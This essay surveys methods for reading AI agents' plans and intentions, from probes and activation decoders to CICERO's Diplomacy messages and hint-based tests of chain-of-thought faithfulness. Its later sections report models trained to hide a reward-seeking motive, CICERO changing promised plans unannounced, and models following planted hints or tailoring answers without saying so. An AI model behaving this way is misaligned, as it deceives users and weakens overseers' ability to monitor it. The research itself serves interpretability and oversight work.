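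Other researchers imitate networks with short programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched a purpose-built programming language for the program that behaved most like it. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and did better on tracks not used in training. These differences were improvements, but they also mean the programs were not doing quite what the networks did.

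### What disappears as the program shrinks

Some networks can be turned into programs without any loss. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) do this with networks whose units, like those in the three-unit network, each output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Each pattern of on and off units therefore gives one linear rule, and a tree of if-then tests can select the right one. They obtained short and effective programs for several control problems. But three units allow at most 8 patterns, while 256 units allow up to about 10⁷⁷, so describing a larger network in human terms means leaving things out.

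The trees that VIPER extracted for Pong show the price. A game runs to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's:

| Questions and endpoints in the tree | Score |
|---|---|
| 31 | 0 |
| 127 | 20 |
| 769 | 21 |

The middle tree captures most of the skill, and gaining the last point takes a tree six times as large. A single question was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 questions and endpoints scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in programs that detect sniffing in recordings of mice. A program two levels deep was simple but inaccurate, while one eight levels deep rivalled a neural network but was harder to understand than the shallower program.

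There are exceptions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that match the original networks and that people can explain and edit. Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with about 40,000 small policies. They rewrote each one as plain Python without loops or hidden operations, then estimated the two kinds of effort Lipton describes. They used running time to estimate the effort of working out one action, and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. The results supported Lipton's view, since trees did better on running time but a small network could beat a tree on file size. On some tasks, readability did not reduce performance. A tree gave the best compromise between the two in Pong, and a small network did in a moon-landing game. But none of the small policies could solve Seaquest,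 a submarine game whose state they described with 180 numbers.

These proxies measure length and effort but capture little of a program's meaning. One of the Python programs drives an underpowered car that must climb out of a valley. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one of them 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575, and takes the action with the highest result. Anyone can carry out the calculation, but the plan a driver would describe as "I'm backing up to get a run at the hill" appears nowhere in the program.

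Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, come closer to the way people talk by expressing chess strategies as logical rules built from a vocabulary chosen in advance. A fork, for example, is a move after which the moved piece attacks two different squares that hold enemy pieces. A program learned rules of this kind from 1,297 moves by beginners, and the rules imitated the beginners better than random play did, as measured by a chess engine. Krishnan and colleagues also report coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies. A fork rule doesn't apply to a position without a fork, so an agent that explained itself with such rules would often have no explanation to give. A second method writes short programs for a robot in a grid. It matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks after trying at most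 63 programs per task, while the earlier method had tried between 295 and 30,278. Krishnan and colleagues leave the question of whether people understand the strategies to future work.

### Prediction or intention

Suppose a distilled tree that people can read agrees with its network in every situation tried. If an intention is whatever pattern best predicts behaviour, as Dennett holds, the tree has captured the network's intention. But the training compared only actions, so the tree may produce them by a different process. For instance, the earlier network that punished whenever its own score dropped to 0 would match a tree that punishes cheating, until a referee's fine lowered the agent's score to 0 when nobody had cheated. Weld and Bansal regard this as the central difficulty with explaining one model through a simpler one, since the explanation inherently differs from how the system works.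 They recommend letting users question the explanation until the users are satisfied.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 questions and endpoints from a network trained on a simplified version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in their trials, but a program that checks every possible situation found one where its paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake, so someone using the tree to understand the network would have wrongly predicted that it would.

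To look for such differences, researchers could change what the agent stands to gain, as Ward and colleagues do in their test for intentions, and check whether the network and the tree react alike. If both stop punishing once a referee has taken away the cheat's gain, the tree has probably captured the network's purpose as well as its moves.

A sentence drawn from a network can also be useful without describing it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used a network trained on a kitchen-management game to find one-line tips for human players, such as "Chef should never plate". The tips significantly improved people's results because the algorithm picked the rule that would most narrow the gap between their performance and the network's. A tip like this shows what people were getting wrong, but describing the network's own strategy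 might take many more sentences.

The most reliable way to make the tree's description faithful is to discard the network and let the tree play, because the tree then chooses the moves it describes. When the VIPER tree turned out to have a flaw, its designers added one question at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses. But people can then read the tree's policy, not the network's, and the tree also only maps each situation to an action. Somebody would still have to give it a plan before it could tell a partner what it intends to do over the next ten rounds.

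## Reading plans and goals from a network's activations

A network that carries a memory from one step to the next may contain the plan that a distilled tree lacks. To look for a plan, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from the network's activations. They let the agent play many games, save its activations at every step, and label each set with something that happened later, such as whether the agent defected two rounds afterward. They train the probe on part of this data and test it on the rest.

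Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe computes

score(k) = w(k) · g,

where g is the list of activations and w(k) is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With activations (2, 1), weights of (1, −1) for "will defect" and (0, 0.5) for "will cooperate" give scores of 1 and 0.5, so the probe predicts a defection.

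### Why accuracy is not enough

Such a probe can predict a punishing agent's next move 95% of the time without detecting a plan. The agent may cooperate in 95% of rounds, so a probe that always answers "cooperate" would be right that often. Or the activations may include a copy of the last round, and the probe may have learned that punishment follows cheating. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on what the agent sees instead of on its activations. If the second probe does just as well, the first gives no evidence that the network had worked out its next move in advance.

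Even if the network itself computes a forecast, it may not use that forecast to choose its actions. Similarly, a speedometer shows a car's speed, but the car drives just the same without it. To find out whether the forecast is used, researchers have to change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent acts on the new plan.

### Routes through a warehouse

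Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took all these steps with an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no separate component for predicting how a move will change the board. Its memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates them three times before every move.

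The probes looked for two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the puzzle. Since "never" is correct for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes with a measure that gives all five answers equal weight. Probes that read only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely improved the scores, so the network seems to store the plan for a square at that square.

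The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, though some have gaps. The routes change as the agent computes. In one example, the arrows first trace a short route that turns out to be blocked, then a longer one that works. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions improved over those updates. During training, readable routes appeared at about the same time as the agent began solving more puzzles when given extra time.

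For the intervention, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size instead.

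| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. But the gap is still large, especially in the last layer, so the agent evidently follows the routes that the probes read.

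It is less clear whether the agent would have stuck to a new route by itself, because Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" signals at every step. They also had to guess in advance what the agent's plans might consist of. This is fairly easy in Sokoban, since the network's memory has a place for each square of the board. A repeated game has no such layout, so it is not obvious where in a network to look for a plan like "punish until the gain is gone".

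### Chess solutions that get lost

A year earlier, Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had found signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible future moves, but the researchers studied the network alone, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square of the changed board into the network's calculation for the original board. The network's preference for the right move often depended heavily on the activations for the square where the player's following move would land. Blocking a single connection between that square and the target of the first move also had an unusually large effect. Probes could read the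 later move from the activations.

Jenner and colleagues did not identify the exact algorithm, and they followed only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this behavior varies greatly between positions.

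Leela's network does not always play the line it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed.

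The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Yet another of the network's outputs, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play because it is usually right. When they pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost.

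Suppose a programmer had used the network's middle layers to generate a message such as "I'm going to sacrifice my queen and mate you in two." People would understand the message, and it would describe a line the network had really worked out, but the network would then play a different move.

### A language model in a maze

Language models can also act as agents, and many write out their reasoning before each action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to move through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares to a goal, one move at a time. They tried to decode its next ten moves from its activations just before and just after its reasoning.

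The decoder was a small network that had to produce all ten moves at once. If it had produced them one by one, it could have used the early moves to work out the rest, and the plan might have been the decoder's own. Larger decoders did not do consistently better, which also suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself.

| Moves that the decoder had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
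|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the network's next move easier to read from its activations, but it made later moves harder to read. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from a broad picture of the task to the immediate choice.

They take the results as evidence of coarse plans beyond the next action, but random guessing is a weak comparison for a walk towards a goal. A decoder that detected only that the goal lay below and to the right could narrow each move to two directions. If both were equally likely, it would predict all five moves correctly about 3% of the time. Much of the 7.3% could therefore come from detecting the goal's rough direction. The agent may also have had no five-move plan to find, since it reasons again before every move.

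Other probes recovered a blurred map of the maze from the activations, with the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. This map helps explain some mistakes, since on average 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Ward and colleagues judge intentions by the agent's own beliefs, and by that standard many of these moves were reasonable attempts to reach the goal.

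The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied in activations from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. It is therefore still unclear how what the probes read is related to what the agent does.

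### A robot with a built-in purpose

Engineers can explicitly train a network to form a readable intention instead of hoping that one develops during training. Lee, Mo and Han (2026) did this in *Act with Intent* with robots that turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. Such robots usually learn by copying demonstrations, which show them what movements to make but not the purpose of those movements.

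Lee and colleagues gave a second model, the teacher, clips of about 1.6 seconds from the demonstrations and had it describe what each accomplished. They then trained the robot's network to reproduce the teacher's internal state at the halfway point of the network's own calculation, using only the current image, the instruction and the robot's position. They call the result the recovered intent. The teacher is needed only during training. On four simulated tasks, the method raised one robot model's success rate from 64.3% to 84.7%.

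The robot uses this state. Replacing it with zeros cut success from 85.5% to 45.5% in one set of trials. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the part of the state that distinguishes tasks, along with the network's predictions about the outcome. Success was 84.5% with a replacement from the same task and 45.2% with one from a different task. They could also change which stage of the task the robot seemed to be in. When they switched a robot to a late stage of putting a spoon on a towel, it went to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper.

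In addition to the intent state, the network predicts the scene at the end of the movement and a sentence describing the movement's purpose, both as lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with the corresponding numbers for about 10,000 movements kept out of training. The predicted scene was closest to the right scene in 72.6% of cases, and the predicted sentence was closest to the right sentence in 1.5%. Neither figure directly measures how well the intent state itself matches images or text.

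Translating the intent state itself into words worked better. A separate decoder turned the state into sentences, which Lee and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 on whether they named the right objects and changes.

| Source of the sentence | Objects | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sentence | 0.314 | 0.195 |
| Intent state | 0.693 | 0.432 |

So a reader of these sentences would usually learn which object the robot was dealing with, but less often what the robot was about to do with it.

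### Turning activations into sentences and back

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing in advance. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text and writes a description of them in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an approximation of the original activations.

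Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Here h is a list of activations, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from z. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between h and AR(z). E is the average over many such lists and over the descriptions the verbalizer might produce for each.

To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

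FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so another Claude model wrote summaries of many pieces of text for the two copies to learn from. The verbalizer learned to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summaries into activations. This brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. The two copies then trained together. The reconstructor learned directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learned by reinforcement, receiving a higher reward when the reconstructor did better. The fraction rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the descriptions became more informative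 on a range of tests.

The error formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The readable style comes from the summaries, and some of the content may too. The model that wrote the summaries was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbalizer learned early to write about expectations and what should come next.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

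Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

To check whether the model was using this information, they edited the description. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then changed the model's activations at the line break:

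new h = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of h. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. The method worked in roughly half the attempts, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activations entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same method worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier research had located the plan. So it may have failed on Opus because the autoencoder read the wrong layer, though the plan may also be spread over several words or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

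Adding "mouse" to a description may simply make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not specify which number to write. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the original behaviour did not appear in the public version of the model.

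The method can also help to find a goal that nobody has guessed. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with the system that graded its answers, and to hide this motive. Its many odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator with access to such descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools. The choice of layer also mattered here, as autoencoders for a later layer produced descriptions of the individual habits but not of the motive behind them.

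### Good reconstruction, false text

The descriptions also contain false claims. The description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. These made-up details are usually close to the topic, and they did not become rarer with training.

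A false description can still allow perfect reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the agent plans to punish its partner" whenever the partner has just cheated. The reconstructor learns to match this sentence with the activations for a recent cheat and reproduces them with zero error. Yet the network may have stored only what the partner did and have no plan at all. Reconstruction requires the two copies to link the sentence to the same activations, but the sentence may mean something different to people.

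In the extreme case, the copies could develop a private code, as happened in some early runs without the initial summaries, where the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

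That still doesn't make each claim true. The reconstructor can ignore a false detail or use it as a hint about the general topic. When the researchers deleted single claims, deleting a true one usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The verbalizer is also a capable language model and may infer things that the activations do not contain. Finally, the descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and a plan could be in that part.

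Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several words, and check them with other methods. When a theme appears can also matter. In one test, Opus 4.6 correctly worked out a sum as 491, received the wrong answer, 492, from a calculator the researchers had rigged, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the network confirmed that the model had relied on its own earlier result.

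### Putting questions to activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the other model's instructions. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or supply the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

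Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike their training. In one, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The researchers warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express doubt, because they weren't trained to express it.

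An oracle can be asked directly about an agent's plans, which is an advantage, but the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Is the agent going to betray me?" may produce a plausible reply without finding anything in the activations. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an unprompted mention in a description stronger evidence. When they trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10%.

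An oracle's answers would be more useful if they came with at least an estimate of how likely each one was to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared several ways of measuring this confidence on the secret-word task. They wanted it to be calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. In the last two columns below, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

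| Model | Right in free text | Right when choosing from 20 words | Ranking by stated confidence | Ranking when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Asking the same question twenty times and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence worked much better, and was the best-calibrated method for free-text answers.

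The best results came from giving an oracle the 20 possible words and comparing the probability it assigned to each. When answering in free text, the oracles often wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when the activations contained enough information to pick out the right word.

The oracles did best when people supplied a finite list of names, which S# has from the start. For an agent in a repeated game, the list might include "cooperate while you do" and "demand the larger share". However, Torrielli and colleagues tested only secret words. An oracle choosing from a list would also pick an entry even if the network had no plan, or had one that people have no name for.

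### Which of these are intentions?

The maze study found information about the future, mostly about the next move. Without a successful intervention at the places where the decoder read this information, it can't yet be called a plan that controls the network's behavior. The secret words are hidden knowledge, and the hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 is a goal, which can lead to many different plans but is not itself a plan.

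Leela's lost solutions are not intentions either, because the network computed them but did not choose them. When it solves a puzzle, a line of future moves does influence its choice of the first move, but it calculates again from scratch at the next position, so it is not committed to the rest of the line.

The robot has an intention in one of the senses that the *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes, the intention with which it acts. Its internal state represents what the current movement is for, and changing that state changes what the robot does. This is only weakly an intention for the future, because the network recomputes it from the current image each time it chooses the robot's movements, and it covers less than two seconds.

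The rhyme is a better candidate for a plan. The model represents the ending before it writes the line, and changing that representation can change the ending several words later. But half of the attempts to do this failed, and a model that writes about a mouse in a house may have represented several possible rhymes without selecting one.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to the full definition. Its routes describe its own future moves, form before it makes them, and guide what it does. It remains unclear whether the agent ever settles on a route or keeps recalculating it, since recalculating on a board that has barely changed would produce almost the same arrows. One could test this by opening a slightly shorter route when the agent is halfway along another, then starting a second copy with an empty memory from the same position. If the copy took the shortcut and the first agent kept to its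 old route, the first agent would have shown the kind of commitment that Bratman describes.

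## Networks that state their plans in words

Researchers had to search the Sokoban agent's activations to find its routes, but anyone can ask a language model what it plans to do and usually understand the answer. It is harder to tell whether the answer matches the model's actual plan and whether the model will do what it said. Both are easier to check if an agent stores its plan in a separate program and uses the network only to put the plan into words.

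### How CICERO planned and spoke

In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, an agent that plays Diplomacy. Players win by occupying supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs before giving orders to their units, and nothing they say is binding. A unit can support another player's attack, so much of the talk is about who will support whom.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built the agent around what they call intents. An intent is a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. During a turn, the program goes through these steps:

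1. It predicts the other players' orders from the board and from its conversations with them.
2. It chooses its own orders, as the best response to those predictions.
3. For the player it is writing to, it considers the orders that player is likely to give and picks the ones that would help CICERO most.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes possible messages that fit these two sets of orders.
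5. Filters remove the bad messages, and CICERO sends one of the rest.
6. Whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, it works out the orders again. At the end of the turn it plays the latest ones.

In the second step, CICERO picks the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u(a) is how well the orders should turn out and τ(a) is the probability that a person would give them after the same conversation. The second term favours orders that fit what CICERO has said, but only slightly. Suppose CICERO has promised its support, and people who make that promise keep it 60% of the time and attack their partner 2% of the time (both figures are invented). The advantage of keeping the promise is then 0.003 × ln 30, or about 0.01. If u runs from 0 to 1, CICERO will attack as soon as that is worth 0.01 more.

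The language model needed examples of messages paired with intents to learn to write messages that fit an intent. Records of about 40,000 games between people contained almost 13 million messages, but the players' final orders did not reliably show what they had meant, because players lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model on exchanges in which the players seemed to be truthful. For each message, this second model predicted what both players would have done if they had agreed and stopped talking at that point. These predictions matched the content of the message in 97% of test cases, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

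Expert players judged 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a similar model that had not seen the intents. One filter then screened for messages that contradicted the plan. It caught 65% of them in a test and removed 24% of all messages. If these figures all applied to the same set of messages, about 3% of the remaining messages would still have contradicted the plan. Another filter removed messages that would hurt CICERO's prospects, for example by warning a neighbour of an attack. CICERO's messages were therefore mostly true to its plan, but they left out the parts that its partner would have most wanted to know.

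CICERO played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know an AI was playing. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

### Plans that changed after the message

Like S#, CICERO has an explicit plan that researchers can read in a log and compare with its messages. But after S# announces a strategy, it normally keeps using the expert behind that strategy for several rounds, whereas CICERO's orders could change several times in a single turn.

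In one position, CICERO was playing France and had just offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed to withdraw, CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would do so, and pulled back its own fleet as agreed. If England answered that it couldn't trust CICERO, CICERO used the fleet to attack Edinburgh. There is nothing wrong with an offer that depends on the reply, but a message from a third player could also change CICERO's plan, and the design did not guarantee that England would learn of the change.

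The intents also contain less than S#'s experts do. They list moves for this turn and a few later ones, but give no reasons or conditions such as "if you cheat". Bakhtin and colleagues write that this limited CICERO's ability to explain its actions. They add that CICERO considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, and did not model how they would affect a relationship over the whole game. In Bratman's terms, CICERO had something closer to Davidson's interim report than to a settled plan.

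### Did CICERO deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, while the *Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by arranging 24 games between copies of CICERO and a total of 69 human players, who knew they were playing against a bot. CICERO won 20 of the games.

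The players marked which of the messages they sent were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues also wrote a program that translated promises into orders and compared them with the orders the sender finally gave.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments found | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
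| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

So CICERO seems to have broken its word less often than people did, but the evidence is rough. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, because it compared specific moves. The percentages are out of all messages, including the many that promise nothing, so they don't show what share of promises either side kept.

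The players, however, took 14.4% of CICERO's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. They were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies in the messages between people. They admitted to telling 273 lies to CICERO and 45 to one another.

Whether CICERO deceived anyone depends on what counts as deception. If deception requires an intention to mislead when the message is sent, CICERO's design ruled most of it out, because it based its messages on the orders it was planning at that moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a broader definition, which also counts changing plans without saying so, because the partner may still act on the old promise. By that definition CICERO did deceive people. Its messages mostly matched its plans when it sent them, but it could change those plans afterward.

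### Planting a hint

Many language-model agents have no separate planner, so the same network writes the message and chooses the move, usually after writing out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Researchers can't easily inspect what produces an answer, so they usually test whether such reasoning is faithful by looking for inconsistencies in behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a plausible argument each time, the two arguments cannot both be the real reasons for its answers.

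A more controlled method is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Have another model judge whether the written reasoning admits that the hint influenced the answer.

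The score is the share of answers changed by the hint for which the hint's influence is acknowledged in the reasoning. If the hint changes 50 answers and its influence is acknowledged in 20 of them, the score is 40%.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or code that seems to reveal the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that such a number depends on how researchers classify the reasoning, so it is not an objective property of the model.

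*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* supports this. In its tests of DeepSeek-R1, the result was close to that of Chen and colleagues when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the reasoning, but much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same reasoning. Some cases are hard to judge. On one legal question, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned to answer B and then noted that the hidden answer key also gave B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus classified this reasoning as relying on the hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

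The same tests covered 30 models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All 30 still followed wrong hints some of the time, although Anthropic had written in 2025 that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the method useless. For example, when a small square marked one of the options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 24% of cases. Models with public weights most often reported using the hints, and GPT-5 did so fairly often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most and rarely mentioned them. The newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hints. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its later model GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder for people to monitor.

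All 30 models admitted using a hint less often when it was right than when it was wrong, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on their own on a second try, but removing the questions where this happened still left a gap of 19 points. Models may leave out a right hint more often because they can find a sound argument for the answer it points to, which would make their reasoning least informative about the hint's influence when everything in it is true.

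### What the reasoning says about a decision

An agent can mention a fact without stating a decision to act on it. It might write "my partner has a short temper" and later give in, without writing that it gave in for that reason. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked whether the reasoning states an intent to tailor the answer.

In one of their 100 scenarios, a user wants advice about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives information about the user's politics. This comes either in the user's message or from a tool, as it would if the model had looked through the user's email. It is either a plain summary ("explicit") or the raw emails, notes or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference ("implicit"). One judge read only the reasoning and another only the answer.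 For each condition, they measured

unadmitted tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those include this fact in their reasoning, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference but leave that fact out of their reasoning.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, even though the text was the same. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when the information was implicit. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably make it state the decision more often.

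Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since there were only two sides to choose from. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm side without the information. Coincidence also can't easily explain why the same text affected the reasoning so differently. The finding matters for agents that negotiate, because much of their information about a partner will come from tools and old messages.

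### Reasoning that the answer needs

Written reasoning can be part of the calculation that produces an answer, or it can merely accompany the answer. A model can copy a hint that says "the answer is B" without writing any steps. If the hint gives the answer only as the result of a long sum, the model may have to write out the sum where anyone can see it.

*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* tested this on 11 models. They followed simple hints without admitting it much more often than a baseline rate, but stayed close to that rate when the hints required computation. For an agent in a repeated game, this suggests that a written calculation of how long to punish is more trustworthy than a remark such as "I value our partnership". The agent may need the calculation to choose its move, whereas it could delete the remark and play the same move. The calculation is more trustworthy only as long as the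 model cannot do it internally.

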